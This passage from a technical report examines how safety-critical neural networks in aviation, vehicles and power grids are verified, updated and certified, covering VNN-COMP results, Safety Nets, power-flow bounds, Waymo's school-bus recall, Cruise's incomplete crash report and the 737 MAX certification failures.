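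Reluplex rounds numbers as it calculates, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors do not guarantee that its proofs are sound. Each proof also covers only one piece of advice. It does not show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision, because that depends on how both aircraft move afterwards. The team left that analysis for future work.

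### A table that corrects the network

A network proven to satisfy all ten properties can still make errors that none of them covers. A Safety Net deals with this by storing a correction for every error the network is known to make. In August 2026, researchers at the German Aerospace Center studied the method in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, using two simplified open-source systems. HCAS gives turning advice, and VCAS advises whether to climb or descend.

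Building and using a Safety Net takes five steps:

1. Engineers divide the possible encounters into a grid and take the correct advice for each grid point from the original table.
2. They train networks on all of these points.
3. They run the networks on every point and store each mistake, with the correct advice, in a lookup table.
4. In flight, the system rounds the current encounter to the nearest grid point and searches the lookup table for it.
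5. If the point is there, the system gives the stored advice. Otherwise, it uses the network's output.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the lookup table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The grid contains every input the network will ever receive, so the researchers could legitimately train and test on the same data, which would normally be a serious mistake. The combined system is correct at every grid point however poor the network is, since a worse network only needs a bigger lookup table.

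The guarantee does not cover the space between grid points. HCAS has 41 bearings, so if they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart. Rounding to the nearest bearing can then shift the position of an aircraft 10,000 feet away by almost 800 feet to one side, and the correct advice for the rounded position may be wrong for the real one. The original tables reduce this problem by interpolating between neighbouring points. An earlier Safety Net by Damour and colleagues (2021) covered continuous regions. They divided the encounters into 304,000 boxes and checked each one with verification tools, including Reluplex. But they considered only one speed for each aircraft and one value for the time remaining before the aircraft lose vertical separation.

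The Safety Nets also save less memory than a comparison with ACAS X suggests. They take up 4.76 MiB for HCAS and 222.83 MiB for VCAS, compared with at least 4 GiB for a full ACAS X table, but HCAS and VCAS are much simpler than ACAS X. A plain list with one byte per grid point would hold all the HCAS advice in about 2 MiB and all the VCAS advice in about 35 MiB, less than the corresponding Safety Nets need. The researchers estimate that tighter storage would cut the VCAS version to about 20 MiB. They also warn that their figures do not predict the size of a certified system, which could need more than a billion grid points per network. Compression would matter much more for a system that large, but nobody has yet shown that the method works at that scale.

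A Safety Net needs a known correct answer for every grid point and a grid small enough to check in full. These requirements rule out most other uses. For a power-flow network with 22 inputs, a grid with only ten values per input would have 10²² points, and checking them all at a billion per second would take more than 300,000 years.

### How large a network the tools can handle

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, from July 2026. The main track had 3,373 queries, each with a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of them, or 94%. It combines straight-line bounds with branching and runs on graphics chips.

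ACAS Xu has become an easy test. Three tools decided all 186 of its queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query. The table compares the winner's results on ACAS Xu with its results on other networks relevant to vehicles and grids.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct advice across whole regions of encounters | 139 proved, 47 false, of 186 |
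| Power flow | 4,000 to 680,000 | Limits hold within a tolerance for loads near a known case | 62 proved, 6 false, of 69 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after tiny pixel changes | 123 proved, of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same label after small to moderate pixel changes | 0 proved, 36 false, of 45 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after pixel changes | 18 proved, of 18 |

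VGG16, the largest network in the table, has a perfect score, while much smaller networks do worse. Its queries start from one image and in some cases change only a single pixel, so the inputs to most of its ReLUs stay on one side of zero. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to what the tools can verify. A supplier who claims to have verified a network with 100 million parameters should also have to state which inputs and which property the proof covers.

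Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. Some errors are hard to detect. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer queries, far more than any other tool. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" would also have scored 200. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

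An aircraft maker that wants to use such a tool in place of tests would have to show that the tool's answers are reliable. One way is for the tool to write out each proof so that a much simpler program can check it. The organisers describe this as a long-term goal. Such checks would also help with tools written by AI, such as Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Claude Code. Vibecheck came second and gave no wrong answers.

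As with NASA's proofs for DAIDALUS, rounding is also a problem, especially in a compressed network. If engineers need an output to stay below 1, they should prove a slightly stricter limit, such as 0.99, and check that the rounding error is always smaller than the difference.

### Worst-case guarantees for power flow

Grid engineers can state what a neural network must not do, because the limits on generators, lines and voltages are already numbers. The most common candidate for a proof is a network that imitates optimal power flow, the calculation that finds the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand within those limits. A trained network produces an answer almost instantly, but nothing in its structure prevents it from giving outputs that would overload a line.

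In *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020), Venzke, Chatzivasileiadis and colleagues calculated how large such a violation can be. They described the trained network with linear equations and gave each ReLU a variable that is 1 if its input is positive and 0 if not. An optimisation program then searched the entire range of permitted loads for the worst violation. On test systems with up to 300 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect), the worst violations were up to about ten times larger than any found by running the networks on sample data. A company that relied on sampling alone could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

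Later studies tried to reduce worst-case errors during training. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021) used systems with 39, 118 and 162 buses and simplified equations that ignore voltage. Penalising networks for breaking generator limits cut the worst violation of those limits by at least 25%. On the 162-bus system, however, one of the improved networks was still 45% away from the optimal cost in the worst case.

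*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) studied the full equations, including voltage, on systems with 57, 118 and 300 buses. Training penalized the networks based on their calculated worst case. For networks that predict generator outputs, this cut the worst violations of generator power limits by at least 55% and reduced the worst voltage violation to at most 10% of normal voltage. For networks that predict voltages, it eliminated line overloads on the 57-bus system and reduced them at least sevenfold on the other two.

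These are large improvements, but a voltage error of 0.1 is still serious, because operators usually keep transmission voltages within 5% to 10% of normal. The true worst-case error may be smaller, since the method calculates an upper bound. For networks trained without the penalty, some of the bounds were too loose to be useful. Developers therefore have to plan for verification when they train a network, and a company that buys a trained network may not get a useful guarantee.

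When the bound is tight, engineers can use it as a safety margin. Suppose a network can exceed a line's 500-megawatt limit by at most 20 megawatts for any load in the stated range. Engineers could retrain it with a limit of 480 megawatts and repeat the proof. If the retrained network exceeds 480 megawatts by no more than 20, it stays within the real limit.

Such a proof applies to only one grid layout, and losing any component covered by the N-1 criterion changes the equations. The usual 300-bus test system has about 400 lines, so covering the loss of each one would take about 400 more proofs, and a real transmission grid can have thousands of buses. The VNN-COMP results for power flow are even narrower. They cover only small changes from loads with a known solution, and the designers chose tolerances for which a simple search found no violations.

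If a grid company already has a run-time monitor that checks each answer, a worst-case proof is probably most useful for showing in advance how far off the network's answers could be, and so how much the monitor and fallback may have to correct.

### What a proof about pixels leaves out

Most proofs about perception concern local robustness. A network is locally robust at an image if it gives the same label to every image whose pixel values each differ from the original's by no more than a small amount *δ*. The vision-transformer queries in VNN-COMP use images with 3,072 values and allow each value to change by up to one brightness level out of 255. Even if each value could only rise by one level, fall by one level or stay the same, a single proof would cover about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images.

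Yet all of those images would look the same to a person. A pedestrian who takes one step changes many pixels by far more than one level, so the proof doesn't cover the next frame from a car's camera. The proof also shows only that the label stays the same. If the network labels a pedestrian as a plastic bag in the first image, a successful proof shows that it makes the same mistake in all 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images.

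Allowing larger changes does not solve this and can make the network less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe networks that researchers trained to be easy to verify on a standard set of small pictures. When a network had to tolerate changes of two brightness levels, it labelled 84% of the unaltered pictures correctly, and a verifier could prove robustness for 66%. For changes of eight levels, the figures fell to 57% and 35%.

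Engineers want to prove that the network reports a pedestrian whenever the image contains one. That requires a rule for recognising a pedestrian from pixel values, which is the same problem as in Goodloe's hummingbird example. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains why attempts to write such a rule fail. An engineer might define a pedestrian as a torso with a head, arms and legs in the right places, but would then have to define a leg in pixels, which is no easier. The rule would also have to cover people in wheelchairs, under umbrellas or half hidden by a parked van. If anyone could write such a rule, the car could run it instead of the network.

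*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) says that researchers largely fall back on local robustness because it does not require them to describe a set of relevant images. Faster tools will not remove the difficulty of describing those images, since even a perfect verifier needs a property to verify. ACAS Xu had one because its inputs were distances, angles and speeds.

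### Proofs about scenes and errors

Researchers have found several ways around the missing definition. One is to describe the scene instead of the pixels. *CAMUS* (2019) proposes including a driving simulator in the proof. The simulator draws a pedestrian from settings such as position and height, so engineers know which images contain one and can state the property in terms of the settings. The proof applies only to pedestrians as that simulator draws them.

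A full simulator is too complicated for most verification tools. *Generate and Verify* (2020) replaces it with a second neural network that learns to turn scene settings into images. The tool then treats this network and the perception network as one large network with a few meaningful inputs. If the proof fails, the tool usually returns the settings that caused the error, and engineers can view the matching image.

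Two VNN-COMP benchmarks show what tools can prove about networks that process images. In the first, one network generates an image of a vehicle from its distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. Of 21 queries about the accuracy of the estimate, the best tools proved eight and found counterexamples to 12. The other benchmark tests a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The benchmark's inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers for the surroundings. Several tools decided all 60 queries, proving 59. Both tasks are far simpler than driving on a city street. Each proof also depends on how well the image-generating network represents reality, and a few numbers cannot describe every kind of weather, dirt and glare.

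A more practical reply for vehicles is to prove that the car is safe as long as perception errors stay within stated bounds. The car in the earlier example follows another at 20 m/s and needs a gap of about 40 metres. If perception may overestimate the gap by up to 10 metres and the front car's speed by up to 2 m/s, the front car might be travelling at only 18 m/s. It would then stop almost 5 metres sooner, which raises the required gap to about 45 metres. If the monitor requires a measured gap of at least 55 metres, the true gap is at least 45 metres. Anyone can check this argument, and it holds for every combination of errors within the bounds.

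This sensibly divides the work between proof, which covers the controller and monitor, and statistical tests, which measure how often perception breaks the bounds. It also gives the perception team a precise target. Like the enlarged detection boxes, the method does not help with objects that perception misses completely. Engineers need a separate limit on missed objects, and the only evidence that perception meets it comes from testing.

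Engineers can also set requirements for how the network's output changes over time. For example, *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) says an object should keep its class from one frame to the next. The software in the Tempe crash repeatedly broke this rule. A computer can check the rule on recorded drives without a definition of a pedestrian, but this only tests the network and doesn't prove that it always follows the rule. The rule also doesn't require the class to be correct, so a network that classified the pedestrian as a plastic bag in every frame would pass.

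### Small controllers and language models

Proof works best for small controllers, which take a few measured quantities and have requirements that engineers can write as inequalities. Some proofs cover the controller and the machine together. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether an energy-like quantity keeps falling in a simulated drone, which would show that the drone settles down instead of spinning out of control. The network has only 275 parameters, and two tools decided all 80 queries, proving the property in 68 of them. A second network stands in for the drone's physics, so engineers still need to show that it matches the real machine. A learned controller for one grid battery should be about as easy to verify, because it needs only a few measurements.

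Language models are at the other extreme because their input is text, and engineers cannot easily describe a range of text inputs with numbers. A vocabulary of 50,000 words and word parts allows about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of only 20 items. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a tool that can only query the model may have to try every prompt, unless the prompts follow a structure it can exploit, such as a fixed grammar. A grid company could impose a grammar on switching commands, but not on operators' questions in plain English.

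Current proofs cover small pieces of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculates guaranteed bounds for attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. Attention is the step that determines how much each earlier word counts. The bounds do not cover the text GPT-2 produces.

Developers can also verify a small filter that sorts messages before they reach the model. In a VNN-COMP benchmark, networks with about 4,000 parameters sort sentences, for example by whether a user is asking if a chatbot is human. The best tools proved 418 of 1,080 queries and found counterexamples for the other 662. Before these networks sort a sentence, a larger model turns it into 30 numbers. Some counterexamples may not matter, because they are sets of numbers that may match no real sentence. The proofs also have a gap, because nobody has verified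 the larger model.

For a control-room assistant, checking the output is easier than proving properties of the network. Engineers cannot prove that a language model's summary will include every crucial alarm, but they can write a short program that compares the summary with the alarm list and adds any that are missing. They can then prove that program correct.

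## Approving updates and learning from operation

Regulators approve one exact version of an aircraft system, called its configuration. The configuration includes the source code, compiler, settings, data files and hardware, and any change to these must go through change control.

An engineer who wants to make a change first writes down the reason. The team then does an impact analysis, using the traceability records to find every requirement, test and neighbouring part that the change could affect. It verifies all of these again and gives the result a new version number, so mechanics can tell which aircraft carry it.

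The same rules apply to a neural network, but following them takes more work. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA wants a fixed model under configuration control, and that even a new processor requires an impact analysis, because the earlier certification does not carry over automatically. A retrained network is a new configuration even if no line of code has changed. Retraining can alter every weight, so engineers cannot trace its effects. For example, training on extra images of cyclists might make a network worse at detecting children. Engineers should therefore repeat all the tests after retraining. The FAA's first approvals will focus on models that stay fixed once deployed.

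Manufacturers also have continued-airworthiness duties after delivery. In the United States, they must report certain failures and defects to the FAA within 24 hours of confirming them. The FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which legally requires every operator to act. In 2015, for example, Boeing found in laboratory tests that a 787's four main generator control units could all shut down together after 248 days of continuous power, because a counter overflowed. The FAA ordered airlines to switch the power off at least every 120 days until new software was ready.

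### Updates over the air and models that drift

Airlines usually install software during maintenance, so a new version spreads through a fleet gradually. A carmaker can send an update to every car overnight, along with any design fault in it.

A grid model can also become inaccurate even if nobody changes it. Ariane 5's reused software failed because the rocket had changed, and a demand forecasting model can gradually become less accurate for a similar reason, as customers install solar panels and heat pumps. Engineers call this model drift. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) recommends monitoring a model's inputs and outputs throughout its service, but finds that practical guidance for this phase is still vague.

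Engineers have to track a model's errors as well as its inputs, because a check on the ODD detects colder weather than the model has handled before, but not a change in how customers respond to ordinary weather. Detecting a shift in the errors takes time. Suppose a forecaster's daily errors average zero, with a typical size of 500 megawatts, and a new data centre adds 300 megawatts of demand that the forecasts leave out. If the daily errors are independent, their average over five days is uncertain by 500 ÷ √5, or about 224 megawatts, so the shift could easily be chance. After 30 days the uncertainty is 91 megawatts and the shift is clear. Controllers are harder to check than forecasters, because nobody later measures what the best voltage command would have been.

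Monthly retraining corrects drift quickly but produces twelve configurations a year, none of which operates through a whole winter. Engineers therefore have to test every configuration on the same few cold spells in the test set. If they keep choosing the version that does best on those cold spells, the test gradually stops being independent.

The US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device manufacturers get a plan for future changes approved in advance, including the tests each new version must pass. A grid company could treat routine retraining in the same way, provided that the inputs, network design and ODD do not change.

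### A workable update procedure

The amount of work should depend on what the update could affect.

| Change | Vehicle example | Grid example | Work before full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine refresh within agreed limits | Updated street map | Monthly retraining of a forecaster | All fixed tests and a short trial without authority |
| New behaviour in the same ODD | New method of predicting traffic | New network design for voltage control | Impact analysis, all fixed tests, a longer trial and a limited release |
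| Wider ODD or more authority | First use on freeways | Move from advice to control | New hazard assessment, then everything above |

Putting a change in too low a class can cause widespread damage. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to Windows computers around the world. Customers could delay new versions of the program, but not data files like this one. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers had already crashed.

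Engineers next run the new version through a fixed set of tests, which should include every past incident. They need to compare the results case by case, because a version that passes more tests overall may still fail some that the old version passed. For example, if the old version passes 9,980 of 10,000 tests and the new one passes 9,990, the update may have fixed 15 failures and introduced five others, all of which someone has to examine.

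The new version then runs beside the old one in shadow mode, where it receives live data and its commands are recorded, but only the old version controls anything. This works well for forecasts, which engineers can compare with what happened the next day. It works less well for controllers. If the new version would have turned left where the old one turned right, the recording cannot show how other drivers would have reacted to the left turn.

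A limited release puts the new version in control of a small part of the fleet. A grid company can instead start with one substation or limit a controller's corrections to 10 megawatts. Regulators can stage a release too. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) describes an exemption for the robotaxi company Zoox that lets the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, widen the company's operating permission as its software matures.

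Before the release starts, engineers should write down the conditions that will end it, such as a single illegal pass of a school bus or a 20% rise in hard braking. They also have to keep the old version ready, with the maps and data it needs. Rolling back is not always safe, because it restores any faults the update repaired.

### How little a short release can detect

Suppose a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis meets 3,000 stopped school buses a week, and an update makes the cars illegally pass one in 1,000 of them. These numbers are invented, but *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer on "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". The chance of at least one illegal pass in *n* independent encounters is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

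| Cars with the update | Length of release | Bus encounters | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 week | 30 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 150 | 2 weeks | 300 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 600 | 2 weeks | 1,200 | 1.2 | 70% |
| 3,000 | 1 week | 3,000 | 3 | 95% |

A two-week release to 150 cars would probably reveal no failures. By the 3/*p* rule, a clean result would rule out only failure rates above 1%, ten times the actual rate. After full release, the fleet would illegally pass about three school buses a week. A trial release could also fall in the wrong season. In July the cars would meet hardly any school buses, and a grid controller released in April would face neither the summer nor the winter peak.

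Frequent events are much easier to measure. If the 150 cars each drive 1,000 miles a week and normally brake hard once every 1,000 miles, engineers would expect 300 hard stops in two weeks. A 20% rise would bring the total to 360, which is unlikely to be chance. Shadow mode works better for rare failures. Running it for one week on all 3,000 cars gives the same 95% chance of exposing the bus fault without any car having to pass a bus.

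### Waymo's school-bus recall

A real fault of this kind reached Waymo's cars in 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces it to a software release of 20 August that it deployed broadly in mid-September. The cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

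Engineers had changed the prediction software, but the fault appeared in the car's decision to move. An impact analysis that covered only prediction accuracy could easily have missed it. A fixed test in which the car must wait until a bus finishes loading would have been more likely to catch it.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October a safety committee decided not to wait for the next regular release. Waymo installed the new software in stages between 5 and 17 November on all 3,067 affected vehicles. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. The formal recall came on 10 December, after all the vehicles had been updated.

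Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reported that five of the 19 violations documented by Austin's school district came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo described its updates. Some of those cars may not yet have received the repair, but this cannot explain an incident on 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how the car correctly stopped and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. The assistant's error was a different cause of the hazard from the one the software repair had dealt with.

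On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and unnoticed violations don't lead to citations.

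Construction zones may turn out to be a similar case. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers Waymo cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Waymo filed it in July, four months before the incidents that led California to order Waymo's cars off freeways.

### Quick repairs and short-lived evidence

The school-bus case is evidence both for and against frequent updates. Waymo repaired its whole fleet within 18 days of deciding to do so, without asking any owner to visit a garage. Aircraft makers can rarely move that fast, and if a rule had required months of testing before every repair, the cars would have passed more buses. But an update had also caused the fault. If each update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, a company that issues ten a year has about a 10% chance of introducing at least one.

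Each update also makes earlier mileage less relevant. A fleet that drives 5 million miles a week and replaces its driving software every eight weeks collects 40 million miles on each release before the count restarts. That is about a seventh of the 275 million failure-free miles that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires.

Miles driven on earlier software releases are still useful evidence about a new one. Waymo's injury rate has stayed low through many releases, which is good evidence that its development process usually produces safe ones. It is weaker evidence about a specific hazard, because a change that affects one bus encounter in 1,000 barely alters the overall injury rate. Evidence about the monitor and fallback also still applies after an update that changes only the network, as long as the new network does not issue dangerous commands more often.

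### How aviation learns from incidents

The NTSB investigates accidents independently of the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer. It cannot force anyone to act, but companies typically adopt its recommendations (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). The NTSB also investigates selected road incidents, including the Austin cases, in which nobody was hurt.

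Many hazards never cause an accident, and aviation has a separate channel for reporting them. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can send confidential reports to NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. Road vehicles have no close equivalent. A driverless car has no driver to write the report, but remote assistants would be well placed to do so.

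Grid companies have something in between. NERC runs a largely voluntary programme of event analysis and publishes the lessons, and a mandatory standard gives equipment owners 120 days to establish whether a relay operation was a mistake. In August 2016 a Californian wildfire caused short circuits on transmission lines, and solar plants producing almost 1,200 megawatts cut their output. Investigators found that many inverters had misread the brief disturbance as a collapse in frequency, and engineers added a delay before the inverters disconnected. As with the school buses, this fix removed only one cause. In a similar fire in October 2017, no inverters misread the frequency, but about 900 megawatts of solar output was still lost, mostly because of how the inverters responded to voltage.

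### What vehicle companies must report

The current federal rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue that April. It applies to crashes in which an automated driving or advanced driver-assistance system was on at any time from 30 seconds beforehand. Companies have five days to report a crash if:

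- somebody dies or goes to hospital
- a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag deploys
- a vehicle needs towing, if the crash involves an automated driving system rather than driver assistance.

For automated driving systems, companies must also report many of the less serious crashes by the 15th of the following month. A company can be fined $27,874 a day for a late, incomplete or false report, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

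Companies used to have one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) defends the longer deadline on the grounds that the agency often did not follow up for several days, and that most companies contact it immediately about notable crashes anyway. For example, when one of Waymo's cars hit a child in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026).

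A more serious weakness is that the order covers only physical impacts, so a company does not have to report a car that illegally passes a school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists media reports as the reason for the agency's first investigation, and Austin's evidence came from cameras on its buses. An email from Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, shows that a NHTSA official was still asking Waymo on 24 November 2025 whether it had a repair, a week after the company had finished it.

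California has partly closed this gap. Since 1 July 2026, its police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech. Companies must also report system failures and immobilised vehicles, which should cover another mass stall like the one in San Francisco. In a July letter quoted in Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), the US transport secretary asked Congress for national data sharing.

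### Cruise's incomplete report

Reporting rules also fail when a company omits important facts. Neither Cruise's first report to NHTSA about its San Francisco crash of 2 October 2023 nor its ten-day update mentioned that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out why. The firm reported that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators the next day. Staff tried to show the full video at those meetings, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but did not point out what happened after the impact. The firm found no intent to deceive in the meetings and blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators.

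California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In November 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work the following month.

Other developers could have learned most from the part that Cruise left out. Its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over when it should have stayed still. Any company whose cars pull over after a minor crash needed to check for the same fault.

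Airline accident investigators read the flight recorders themselves, whereas under its crash-reporting order NHTSA starts with the company's own description of the crash. The company can ask NHTSA to keep three entries in the report confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its ODD, and the written account of the crash. Engineers at other companies would need those entries to connect a crash with a particular update.

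## Organising independent review and approval

Test results, proofs and incident reports protect people only if somebody with the power to stop a release examines them. In American civil aviation, the FAA has that power. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the FAA certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. A supplier therefore can't get a neural network certified once for use in all aircraft.

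Airlines cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has issued a type certificate for the design. The manufacturer also generally needs a production certificate, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. Inside the company, DO-178C requires someone other than the developer to do the checking for 30 of the 71 objectives at DAL A. The number falls to 18 at DAL B, five at DAL C and two at DAL D.

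### Delegates and NASA's outside reviewers

The FAA can't examine every drawing and test report, so the law lets it appoint the manufacturer's employees to act for it. Boeing calls these employees authorised representatives. They can approve or reject evidence for the FAA while Boeing pays their salaries. The FAA gains specialists who know the aircraft well, but their duty to the FAA may require them to delay their employer's product. EASA similarly approves a company's design organisation and relies on engineers there to verify compliance.

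NASA's independent verification and validation programme separates reviewers from developers more fully. NASA set it up in West Virginia in 1993, after reviews following the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger called for independent checks of software. The reviewers choose their own methods, answer to managers outside the project and get most of their money from NASA's safety organisation. A project manager who dislikes their findings therefore cannot cut their budget. The reviewers work on NASA's most expensive and critical missions, and start with the requirements rather than waiting for finished code. They can't cancel a launch themselves, but safety officials can take a disagreement as far as NASA's administrator.

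Outside reviewers can still pay too little attention to a supplier they know well. In December 2019 Boeing's Starliner capsule failed to reach the International Space Station on an uncrewed test flight because its clock was 11 hours wrong. Boeing had tested the software in sections instead of running the whole mission from start to finish. A NASA manager later explained that the agency had paid more attention to SpaceX than to Boeing because SpaceX's methods were less familiar. A grid company could make the same mistake with a familiar supplier that adds AI to an established product.

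### How the 737 MAX passed its reviews

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the most detailed account of how a dangerous design was approved. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its language is partisan in places, but it draws on internal emails, test records and interviews. The table compares what people at Boeing knew with what reached the FAA.

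| Date | What happened at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot took over 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic" | Four authorised representatives knew, but the committee found no evidence that they told the FAA |
| 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to limit costs, certification work and pilot training | A representative agreed, and the committee found no evidence that the FAA heard about it |
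| 2015–2016 | Representatives raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation | The concerns stayed inside Boeing |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS | Hours later, FAA officials who did not know of the change let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
| 2017–2018 | Boeing delivered aircraft whose warning of a sensor disagreement did not work | A representative knew and did not tell the FAA |

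The 2016 redesign should have prompted a review of the hazard assessment. The first version could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail by 0.6 degrees, and acted only when the angle of attack and the g-forces were both high. The new version could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees at low speed, without high g-forces. It could also act again after the pilot had corrected it, as it did more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight that crashed. Boeing decided that the hazard grade could stay the same and did not send the FAA any certification documents describing the change. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not.

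The hazard grade also explains why MCAS used only one sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two for measuring its angle to the oncoming air. Boeing had graded unintended activation as only "major", so aviation's ban on catastrophic single failures did not apply. Federal guidance assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds, but Boeing's test pilot had taken more than ten.

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. A company that copied the process exactly could therefore repeat the failure. To avoid this, a carmaker or grid company should have the people who graded an AI system's hazards review every increase in its authority, and should give its outside reviewers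 the raw test results.

Delegation had also grown, and by 2016 Boeing was doing 87% of the certification work, including flight controls, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had just 47 employees, World of Aviation reported. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

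Government employment does not guarantee independence either. The House committee describes FAA managers who overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing, in one case over lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% of respondents believed safety concerns would not be addressed.

In December 2020 Congress banned interference with delegates, gave the FAA a say in choosing them, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. But the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. In June 2026 two of the watchdog's 14 recommendations were still open, including one that the FAA update its rule on adding new technology to old designs.

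### Who approves a vehicle

American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. They do not need a type certificate, and NHTSA does not approve a model before it goes on sale. The agency tests some vehicles afterwards and can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. No federal standard includes a test of whether software can drive safely in traffic, so a company can add a driverless system to an ordinary car without federal approval. Zoox needed an exemption because its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, and several standards are written for vehicles that have them.

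States have filled part of the gap. The table compares their approach with those that require approval in advance.

| Place or rule | Who decides before release | Main basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| US federal rules | The manufacturer | Standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags |
| California | Two state agencies | Permit applications, test history and safety plans |
| European Union | A national approval authority | Documents, tests and an audit of the company's safety management |
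| Britain | The government | Whether the vehicle drives safely and legally without human monitoring |
| UN Regulation 157 | A national approval authority | Requirements and tests for automated lane keeping on motorways |

The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles date from 2022 and initially limited production to 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 holds automated vehicles to the standard of a careful and competent human driver. The British government planned to license pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

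Regulation 157 comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules also apply in many countries outside Europe. In January 2026, a UNECE working group agreed a draft regulation for automated driving in general and sent it to the full vehicle forum for a vote in June. Under the draft, authorities would audit a company's safety management, review its safety case, run tests and monitor vehicles in service. A parallel text suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

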